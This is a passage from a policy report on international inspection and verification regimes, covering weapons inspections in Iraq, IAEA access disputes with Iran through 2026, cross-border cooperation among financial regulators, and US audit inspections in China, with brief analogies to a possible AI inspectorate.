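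On 16 December Butler withdrew his staff on American advice. Hours later, while the Council was still discussing his report, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, which Russia and China condemned. The strikes ended what access remained, and Iraq did not readmit disarmament inspectors for almost four years.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

UNSCOM could not have found hidden weapons without help from intelligence agencies. PBS traces this reliance to 1991. The United States lent UNSCOM U-2 spy planes, and from 1996 foreign agencies also helped it intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved material before an inspection. All this was arguably within UNSCOM's mandate.

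In January 1999 US officials acknowledged to reporters that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system for about three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government. If the report was accurate, UNSCOM may not have intended to spy, but Iraq could no longer be sure what UNSCOM's equipment was doing. The December 1998 bombing had also hit the security organisations that inspectors had been investigating, which strengthened the suspicion that their work had helped to choose targets.

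Iraq had called inspectors spies for years, often to excuse obstruction, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. Russia called for the dismissal of Richard Butler, who led the UN inspection body UNSCOM, and he left in mid-1999. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. An AI inspectorate staffed by experts on loan from governments would face the same suspicion, which would be more justified if they could copy a model's weights.

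### UNMOVIC and the return of inspectors

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained from the vote, and Iraq refused to admit the new commission. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea, took charge of UNMOVIC. His inspectors were UN employees, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and paid their salaries. Blix accepted information from intelligence agencies but would not give them any in return.

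Iraq agreed to inspections in September 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm. It let inspectors enter the presidential sites on the same terms as any other place, freeze movement around a site, and interview people in Iraq or abroad without an Iraqi official present. A false declaration combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach". The resolution did not expressly authorise force, and Council members later disagreed about whether it was enough to justify a war.

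Inspections began on 27 November, and UNMOVIC carried out 731 of them at 411 sites in less than four months. Blix told the Council in January that Iraq had given access everywhere, and promptly in all but one case. Private interviews were harder to arrange, since many scientists wanted an official or a tape recorder in the room. In February Saddam issued a decree banning work on prohibited weapons, more than 11 years after the original deadline.

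The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads but no stockpiles. They also determined that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and oversaw the destruction of about 65 of these missiles, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American think tank.

In March 2003 UNMOVIC completed a document that grouped about 100 unresolved disarmament issues into 29 clusters. In many cases Iraq said it had destroyed weapons but could not prove it. Blix had warned the Council not to assume that missing weapons still existed, but the American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and Blix said the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

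### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. Duelfer, who had led the palace visits in 1998, published its main findings in October 2004.

| Programme | Inspectors' position before the war | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No evidence of a revival | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
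| Chemical | Destruction of about 1.6 tons of the nerve agent VX and many munitions unverified | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991; only a few old munitions left |
| Biological | Could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed everything | Stocks apparently destroyed in 1991 and 1992; complete destruction not proven |
| Missiles | Some old missiles unaccounted for; Al Samoud 2 over the limit | No sign that Iraq had kept its old long-range missiles; designs for new ones |

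The inspectors were closer to the truth about Iraq's weapons than the governments that went to war. The Iraq Survey Group concluded, however, that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Some of its evidence came from prisoners with reasons to protect themselves, and looters had destroyed some records. Nobody has since found a stockpile that contradicts its findings.

Despite the obstruction, inspectors supervised the destruction of most of the weapons Iraq declared. UNSCOM (1998) listed 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions (some empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the main biological weapons plant. Most of this work was done by 1996, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives.

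Iraq caused much of the remaining uncertainty itself. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles in 1991 and secretly kept 85 more, along with all its biological weapons. It later said it had destroyed these hidden weapons that summer, without the international supervision that Resolution 687 required. By October 1998 UNSCOM had accounted for at least 43 of 45 missile warheads built for chemical or biological agents, according to a copy of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report. But it could not confirm the fate of 15,900 empty munitions that Iraq claimed to have melted down. An AI developer that deleted a dangerous model without witnesses would have the same difficulty proving that no copy remained.

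Iraq's refusals were a poor guide to what weapons it still had. In 1991 it tried to hold on to papers about a real nuclear weapons programme. By the time it closed the palaces to inspectors in 1997, it apparently had no stockpiles left to hide. The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, and he also feared for his own safety. Admitting the truth would also have exposed his officials' many earlier lies.

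An inspectorate can reasonably report that a refusal left a question open, and states can punish the refusal itself, but it was a mistake in 2003 to treat refusal as proof of hidden weapons. Iraq seems to have withheld even evidence in its own favour. The Iraq Survey Group recovered papers, reportedly never shown to the UN, in which Iraq had apparently tried to account for all 819 of its imported Scud missiles by serial number.

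## Disputed inspector access in Iran, 2003 to 2026

The Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors after a war. Iran, by contrast, twice agreed to give the IAEA more access than its safeguards agreement required, and both times withdrew that access when the deal it was part of broke down. Since the bombing of June 2025, Iran has also shut inspectors out of most of the sites that the safeguards agreement requires it to open.

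In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. It signed that December and applied the Protocol without ratifying it.

Even this access was too narrow to settle the IAEA's questions. In September 2005 the agency told its Board that it also needed to see individuals, purchasing records and certain military-owned workshops. The Board could ask Iran for these things, but such a request does not bind a state unless the Security Council backs it, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2008). Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, thinks Iran's cooperation had become a bargaining chip and delayed the Board's report to the Council by more than two years. The Board made that report in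 February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol the same month.

### How the 24 days ran

Iran accepted the Protocol again in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the July 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU in which it limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. It applied the Protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran also allowed daily visits to Natanz and electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors. The agency could have up to 150 designated inspectors for Iran, generally from countries that had diplomatic relations with Iran, which ruled out Americans.

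Section Q of the deal's first annex (UN Security Council, 2016) covered suspicious places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran to clarify them. This stage had no deadline, but the agency decided when to end it and could then request access in writing.

If the International Atomic Energy Agency had requested access to a warehouse outside Tehran on 1 February 2016, Iran could have offered an alternative, such as documents or a visit to a different place. If the two sides had not resolved the matter by 15 February, the dispute would have gone to the Joint Commission, made up of the eight participants in the 2015 nuclear deal. The Commission would have had until 22 February to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran would have had until 25 February to do it.

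The Commission could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran, Russia and China each had a vote, but together they could not block a decision backed by the United States, the EU and the three European states. *Annex IV*, the Commission's rules as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), set no quorum, so members could not block a decision by staying away.

Only the IAEA could start this process. The Israeli research institute INSS pointed out that a government with its own evidence had to persuade the agency to act. For challenge inspections of chemical sites, a government makes the request, not the inspecting agency.

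### Whether 24 days was too long

President Obama said on the day of the agreement that inspectors would have access "where necessary, when necessary" and that the arrangement was permanent. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, replied that inspectors would get access within 24 days, if five parties agreed, and only for 15 years. The Protocol had no 15-year limit, but it also had no procedure for overruling Iran.

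Critics objected to the outcome as well as the delay. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* notes that the Commission did not have to decide in favour of access and could have told Iran to hand over documents instead. The word "advise" in the text also left some doubt about how far the Commission's decisions would bind Iran, although the next sentence says that Iran "would implement the necessary means" within three days. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by NIAC, an Iranian-American group that supported the agreement, calls the decisions binding.

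Supporters could point out that the 24 days limited how long a dispute could last, and that the Protocol's normal notice of 24 hours still applied. Without that limit, an argument over access could go on indefinitely. By its own terms, Section Q does not affect the agency's rights under the Protocol.

Whether Iran could have cleaned up a site in that time depends on what it had been doing there. In 2003 it kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for several months while it renovated the building. The inspectors still found enriched uranium particles. In 2004 they took samples at Lavisan-Shian, a Tehran site that Iran had razed before they arrived, and found no nuclear material. The agency said the demolition would have made any nuclear material very hard to detect.

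Secretly enriching uranium for a bomb takes machines and material that would be difficult to remove without a trace in 24 days. But the deal also banned work that needs no uranium, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions. A team could delete those in an afternoon, and wall samples would not reveal them. The supporters were therefore right about the large plants that a bomb programme needs, but the critics were right about small experiments and computer work.

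### Parchin and the military sites

Any such deadline came too late for the dispute over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Iran refused access to the suspected building from early 2012, and satellite images over the next few years showed Iran demolishing structures and removing soil nearby.

Chin and Lincy note that Iran and the IAEA agreed a "separate arrangement" for Parchin alongside the 2015 deal. They did not publish it. That September, Iranian technicians took samples from a building there under the agency's monitoring and, according to Iran, without inspectors present. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, visited soon afterwards and found the building empty, with signs of recent renovation. He said the agency could vouch for the samples.

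Opponents of the deal attacked the awkward precedent of letting the suspected state collect the evidence, but the delay probably did more harm. In December 2015 the agency reported that the samples did not support Iran's claim to have stored chemicals at the site, but that Iran's work there since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to check. It found only two particles of processed uranium, too few to settle the question. It also concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. The Board closed the matter that month.

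Iranian leaders continued to say that military sites were off limits, and a government spokesman repeated this in August 2017 after the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, had pressed the IAEA about them. The deal contains no such exemption. It says that access requests "will not be aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities", which restricts the reasons for a request but not the location. Amano said that the agency made no distinction between civilian and military locations. Goldschmidt had argued in 2008 that inspectors must be able to visit military sites, under managed access if necessary, because a weapons programme would probably involve the armed forces.

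### The refusal of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in mid-2019.

In January 2020 the IAEA asked under the Additional Protocol to visit two places where it suspected Iran had used or stored nuclear material in the early 2000s. Iran refused, saying the agency's questions rested on fabricated information, a reference to documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran archive in 2018. In June the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Iran to comply, with Russia and China voting against.

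Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, then went to Tehran and announced an agreement on 26 August. Iran let the inspectors in "voluntarily", and the IAEA said that, based on the information it had, it did not want to visit any more undeclared places. Inspectors visited both sites by the end of September. Their samples contained processed uranium, even though about seven months had passed since the request and satellite images had shown signs that Iran had been cleaning up one of the sites since 2019.

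Nobody used the 24-day procedure. The IAEA could rely on the Protocol alone, and the American withdrawal had made it harder to win a vote in the Commission. A decision still required five votes, but the Europeans and the EU had only four. They would have needed Russia or China, and both had just sided with Iran at the Board.

### Cameras without recordings

In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law telling the government to stop applying the Protocol unless other countries eased sanctions on Iran's oil and banks within about two months. They did not, and Iran ended the extra access on 23 February 2021. Because Iran had applied the Protocol only provisionally, it did not have to withdraw from a treaty in force.

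Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, a rule that obliges a state to give the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA disputes that Iran had a choice about this rule. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls the rule a legal obligation under Iran's safeguards agreement, and says that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not follow it.

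Grossi saved part of the monitoring through a temporary arrangement. Cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran held the footage and would hand it over only if the sanctions ended. Iran never handed it over. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over the uranium found at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal. About 40 others stayed because the ordinary safeguards agreement required them.

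Since February 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, and it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran could in theory have installed some of them at a site unknown to inspectors.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the Cairo agreement

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material was a breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked on the morning of 13 June, and the inspectors never visited the plant. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

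The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and soon withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

The bombing may explain why inspectors could not work in June, but Iran still kept them away from the damaged plants when they were ready to return. A visit would have shown what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. If enriched further, it would be enough for up to ten bombs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

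On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began a procedure to bring back the UN sanctions that the Council had lifted under the 2015 deal. They offered to delay it if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on 9 September, less than three weeks before the sanctions were due to return.

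Grossi told the Board the next day that the text was confidential (IAEA, 2025). The agreement covered every declared facility, including the bombed ones, but inspections had to follow Iran's new internal procedures, as World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reported. Iran could therefore still delay inspections through its domestic process. By 12 November it had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

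By February 2026 Iran had let IAEA inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. But at the damaged sites the agency had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels on 6 February. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

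### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

The European move relied on an unusual clause in Resolution 2231, the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the earlier UN sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could ordinarily veto new sanctions, but under this clause a Western power could veto the resolution Iran needed to stop the old ones from returning.

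The United States had tried to use this clause in 2020, but most of the Council rejected the attempt because Washington had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany were still in it. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September 2025, when nine members voted against it, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September (27 September in New York).

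Six earlier Security Council resolutions also came back into force. They order Iran to suspend enrichment and let the IAEA verify this, and call on it to apply the Additional Protocol. Russia, China and Iran deny that the procedure used to restore the resolutions was valid. On the Western reading, Iran must now comply with them as well as with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA reports on both at its Board's request, but has not been able to verify any of the suspensions the resolutions require.

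### From the 2026 war to December

Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On the 28th the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting some nuclear sites. Inspections stopped completely until 1 June, when the IAEA began a three-day visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

In mid-June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Tehran insisted the main sites would stay closed until a final deal. Inspectors did not visit those sites afterwards.

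In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments behind the referral said that the agency's Statute required it and that the Board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran another chance. The Council does not appear to have acted on the referral. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in late October. In November he proposed "incremental steps" toward restoring access.

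Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that the inspectors would not return until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected they would help measure how well the American weapons had worked. Four days later, Iran's ambassador told the Board that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Russia and China joined Iran in asking for credible guarantees against further attacks before inspections resumed. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme said the agency could not make demands while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

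Iran's fear of another attack is reasonable, since a hostile air force could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose targets. That fear gives Iran grounds to negotiate over how the agency handles such information, but it does not explain why the agency has had no recent access to undamaged research reactors, whose locations are publicly known. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four Western powers told the Board no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

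This is what the IAEA can see at the start of December 2026:

| Place or material | Last access | What the agency knows now |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | Enough for its regular checks |
| Other undamaged facilities | Between June 2025 and February 2026, except one under construction | Nothing from inspections since the new war began |
| Bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Before the June 2025 strikes | Outside damage, from satellite images |
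| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Neither its exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Before the June 2025 strikes | An estimate for 13 June 2025, with no current amount or location |
| Centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | No current count of machines |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects only three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the units at Bushehr, two of which are unfinished. The agency told its Board in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This finding reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran has moved the uranium or started work on a bomb.

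### Why the sanctions returned and the inspectors did not

The 24-day limit may have discouraged Iran from hiding a large plant while the deal was working, but there is no way to tell, because nobody ever used the procedure. The Commission's voting rule had a more obvious flaw. It could overcome opposition from Russia and China only while the United States was a member, and the drafters had not planned for the United States to leave, since it had pushed hardest for inspections. Requiring only a majority of the remaining members would have avoided this, although Iran might not have agreed to it.

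The automatic sanctions worked as their drafters intended, taking effect over the objections of two permanent members. The threat of them probably helped to produce the Cairo agreement, but they gave much less leverage once imposed. American sanctions had been badly damaging Iran's economy since 2018, so the UN measures added less than they would have in 2015, and the Europeans had no comparable threat left.

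Sanctions also did not give the IAEA any new means of entering sites. In 2008 Goldschmidt had proposed that the Council agree in advance to a different automatic consequence, giving inspectors temporary extra rights in any state that the Board found in breach, including access to people, documents and military sites. A state that refused would have lost all military cooperation with other countries. The Council never adopted the idea. It would have given the agency a stronger legal claim after June 2025, but Iran was already refusing access that it undoubtedly owed.

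## How financial regulators collect evidence and inspect firms for one another

Financial regulators seldom send officials abroad to collect evidence. They usually ask the foreign authority to collect it with its own powers, and they exchange information this way thousands of times a year. They still depend on foreign governments, as inspectors did in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, where each government could stop an inspection by refusing entry.

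A trader in one country can use a bank in a second to manipulate share prices in a third. To help securities regulators investigate such fraud together, their international association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), wrote a standard agreement, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002). Regulators that sign it declare that they have the legal power to obtain certain evidence for one another and that they intend to use it. The agreement is not a treaty and creates no binding obligations.

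### A request from Washington to London

A British case shows how a request works. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was suing an American firm over short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the American firm had allegedly sold short the shares of companies that two investors were about to finance on its advice. On 24 July 2009 the SEC asked the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, to help it obtain documents about the two investors, whom it had not accused of anything. The investors' accountants were in London, where the FSA could enforce a demand but the SEC could not.

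Under the memorandum, a regulator asking for help must describe the facts of its case, the evidence it wants and why. It must name the laws that someone may have broken and pass on anything it knows about who holds the evidence. The other regulator then collects the evidence using its own powers, officials and procedures. If it questions a witness, the requesting regulator can suggest questions and, where local law allows, send someone to listen.

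The regulator that receives the evidence may use it for the investigation described in the request and for any related court case, including a criminal one. It needs the other regulator's consent to use it for anything else, and must keep the material confidential in the meantime.

In the British case, the two investors went to court and at first won, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the FSA in 2010. It held that the FSA did not have to question the SEC's reading of American law or its need for the documents. The memorandum gives companies no right to challenge a request, but it does not override national law, so a company can still challenge the local regulator in the local courts.

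A regulator can refuse to help if doing so would break its own country's law, or if prosecutors there have already charged the same people over the same facts. It can also refuse "on grounds of public interest or essential national interest". It has to explain a refusal and discuss it with the regulator that asked, but nobody can overrule the refusal.

### What members must be able to obtain

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) is a second agreement for regulators with stronger powers. The two agreements cover the following evidence:

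| Evidence | 2002 memorandum | 2016 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Documents already in the regulator's files | Yes | Yes |
| Bank and brokerage records that let investigators reconstruct a trade | Yes | Yes, including orders that never led to a trade |
| Names of the people who own or control a company | Yes | Yes |
| Witness statements | Yes | Yes, and the regulator must be able to make a witness attend |
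| Auditors' work papers | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Freezing of assets | Not mentioned | Where national law allows it |
| Phone and internet customer records, and recordings that regulated firms keep | Not mentioned | Only from members that join at the higher level |

The 2016 agreement also gives regulators seven working days to acknowledge a request and another seven to report on progress if the other side asks. The older agreement sets no deadlines.

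A regulator must show that it can help others before it can join either agreement. For the 2002 memorandum, it fills in a questionnaire and attaches the laws that give it each power. It must show, for example, that it can help even when its own country has no interest in the case, and it must disclose any bank secrecy or blocking laws. It must also identify the laws that require firms to keep the relevant records, and for how long, because a regulator cannot obtain records that firms have already thrown away.

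A team of enforcement specialists from other members checks the applicant's answers against its laws. A screening group makes a recommendation, and three senior IOSCO officials decide. An unsuccessful applicant learns which powers it lacks. If it commits to seeking them from its parliament, IOSCO lists it in Appendix B until the law changes. DerivSource, a financial trade publication, reported that the South Korean and Uruguayan regulators moved from that list to full membership after gaining the powers they lacked.

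Many countries had such gaps. When 67 jurisdictions had qualified, another 43 had been screened but still had obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*. IOSCO wanted every member to sign by 2013, and that September it began to penalise those that had not, according to CLMR's *IOSCO Reinforces Standard on Cross-Border Cooperation* (2013). Over 12 months, they were to lose the right to nominate leaders, sit on policy committees and vote, according to Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation*. When the penalties began, 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed.

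By the end of 2024, 130 of 157 eligible regulators had signed the memorandum, according to IOSCO. Its 2026 work plan puts the number at 131, and Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that Belize's regulator was the latest to join, in May. Members exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, compared with 526 times in 2006, and about 63,000 times in all. These figures do not show how often regulators refused requests or answered too late to be useful. IOSCO evidently sees some problems, because in 2024 it introduced a handbook for dealing with members that do not meet their commitments, and it can suspend or expel such members.

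IOSCO's enhanced multilateral MOU has spread more slowly than the original. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed it in May 2025, joining 27 others, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. IOSCO has set up a working group to find out why more regulators are not applying. One likely reason is that many parliaments are reluctant to let a financial regulator collect phone records.

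### American powers in a foreign case

A regulator can help a foreign counterpart only if its own law lets it investigate matters that may be legal at home. Congress gave the SEC this power in 1988, in section 21(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act. If the French regulator suspects that someone traded on inside information through a broker in Chicago, the SEC can order the broker to hand over its records, even if the trade broke no American rule.

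For the SEC to be able to help, a foreign regulator only has to state that it is investigating a possible breach of its own securities laws. The SEC can then demand documents and testimony from any person or company, including those it does not regulate, according to its *International Enforcement Assistance*. An SEC staff paper (2004) gives banks, telephone companies and internet providers as examples. If the recipient refuses, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, as the FTC must.

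The SEC doesn't have to help a foreign regulator. When deciding whether to help, it must consider whether the regulator has agreed to do the same in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest. Congress also lets the SEC withhold a foreign regulator's records from freedom of information requests if disclosure would break the foreign country's law.

The United States gains a good deal from exchanging information with foreign regulators. In the 2003 financial year, the SEC made 309 requests to foreign regulators and answered 344 from them. The next year it made about 330 and answered about 340. Its staff wrote that the more information a regulator shares, the more it is likely to receive. Similar rules in other countries make the exchange useful to all sides, since most countries have both stock markets and people who break the rules of foreign ones.

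Under the memorandum, a regulator will not refuse help merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country, so countries can have different rules. Members still need to regulate broadly similar subject matter, and their firms need to keep similar records, such as bank statements, which look much the same across countries.

### Supervisory colleges for large banks

Bank supervisors need regular information about firms that have done nothing wrong, because records exchanged after a suspected fraud do little to show whether a foreign bank is about to fail. They share this information in supervisory colleges, each a standing group of the authorities that oversee one international bank.

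HSBC has its headquarters in London, so Britain is its home country and the Bank of England's supervisory arm oversees the whole group. Hong Kong, where HSBC is one of the largest banks, is a host, as are the United States and many other places. The home supervisor chairs the college and shares its view of the group's main risks, capital and access to cash, along with inspection plans and findings. The host supervisors report on HSBC's local business. In many colleges, a small core group sees the most sensitive material and the other hosts get a summary.

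Members of a supervisory college sign confidentiality agreements, and each obtains its information under its own national law. Most colleges cannot give orders to a bank or to a member. In the EU, the supervisors must also try to agree on how much capital a bank needs, and the European Banking Authority can step in if they do not.

Supervisors already had such contacts before the 2008 financial crisis, but they failed in several important cases. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took deposits over the internet in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. Because it did this through branches, the Icelandic supervisor was responsible for judging whether the bank was sound, and the British and Dutch authorities could do little except ask it for information. When Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, more than 400,000 British and Dutch savers lost access to their money. Britain froze the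 bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law, and the president of the Dutch central bank later said that Icelandic officials had misled him.

Lehman Brothers managed its cash from New York, collecting it from subsidiaries and sending back what they needed. When the parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, its large London subsidiary was left without cash and had to go into administration the same day. British supervisors oversaw the subsidiary, but its survival depended on decisions in New York.

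A lack of information is a less likely explanation for the case of Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years, yet they assessed the bank's condition differently in the crisis. A joint rescue at the end of September lasted only days before the Dutch government bought the Dutch part of the bank.

A home supervisor with bad news about a bank has a strong reason to keep it from host supervisors, who may order the local branch to keep its cash in the country, which can bring down the bank. No agreement on information sharing removes this incentive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for a college of supervisors for every major international bank. The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, published principles for running these colleges in 2010 and revised them in 2014. Colleges have made contact routine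 and given supervisors time to learn whom they can trust, but a host supervisor still sees mainly what the home supervisor chooses to share.

### American inspectors in foreign audit firms

The United States chose a more intrusive method for auditors, the accountants who check companies' published figures. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a company listed on an American exchange must register with the Board and accept its inspections, wherever the firm is based. The Board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

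The audit regulator's inspectors pick a sample of an audit firm's audits, read the work papers (the notes and evidence behind the auditor's opinion) and question the firm's staff. They then publish a report on the audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion.

Registration binds the firm but does not give American officials a right to work abroad, so the Board negotiates with each country's audit regulator. The two often inspect together. Several European countries kept the Board out for years over concerns about professional secrecy and data protection, and most let it in once they had agreed on rules for handling the files. The Board has now inspected firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

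### China's refusal

China resisted for much longer. Its government argued that work papers could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections on its territory would infringe its sovereignty. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep the papers in mainland China and gave Chinese regulators the main role in any inspection. The Board could not fully inspect firms in Hong Kong either, because much of their work concerned companies with mainland operations. By then hundreds of Chinese companies had sold shares to American investors.

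The SEC tried to get the papers directly from the auditors. In 2011 it asked a court to enforce a subpoena against Deloitte's Chinese firm over its audits of Longtop, a software company accused of fraud. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Action to Enforce Subpoena*, the SEC argued that every factor a court would weigh, including the firm's nationality and the lack of other ways to get the papers, favoured an order. The firm did not reply at first. At a hearing that October, its American lawyer sat in the public gallery without formally appearing, and the judge noted that the SEC had not yet served the firm with its application.

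The firm risked punishment under Chinese law if it complied. China's securities regulator had signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2007, but the SEC complained that its requests there for audit papers had failed. The memorandum's 2002 text does not mention audit papers, and it allows regulators to refuse requests in the national interest.

In 2012 the SEC began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks and one other firm. In January 2014 an SEC judge barred the four from auditing American-listed companies for six months. The firms appealed, so the ban never took effect, and a year later each paid $500,000 to settle. Meanwhile, the Chinese regulator had given the SEC the Longtop papers, and the SEC dropped its court case. The Board also reached an agreement with Beijing in 2013 on handing over documents for particular investigations, but even after the settlements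 it could not carry out an ordinary inspection.

### The threat of removal from American exchanges

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented roughly $300 million in sales. The scandal helped push through Congress the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. If a foreign government's position prevents the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from fully inspecting a company's auditor, the SEC must put the company on a public list. The Act, as passed, bans the company's shares from trading in the United States after three consecutive years on the list.

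In December 2021 the Board formally found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The SEC then named more than 150 companies that used such auditors, including Alibaba. The penalty fell on the companies even though Beijing was refusing the inspections, presumably because Congress expected them to press their government for a deal.

The two sides reached an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to the American side, the Board would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete work papers with nothing blacked out, keep the information they needed and interview anyone involved in the audits. They could view some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not copy them. China's regulator, however, said that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take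 part in the interviews.

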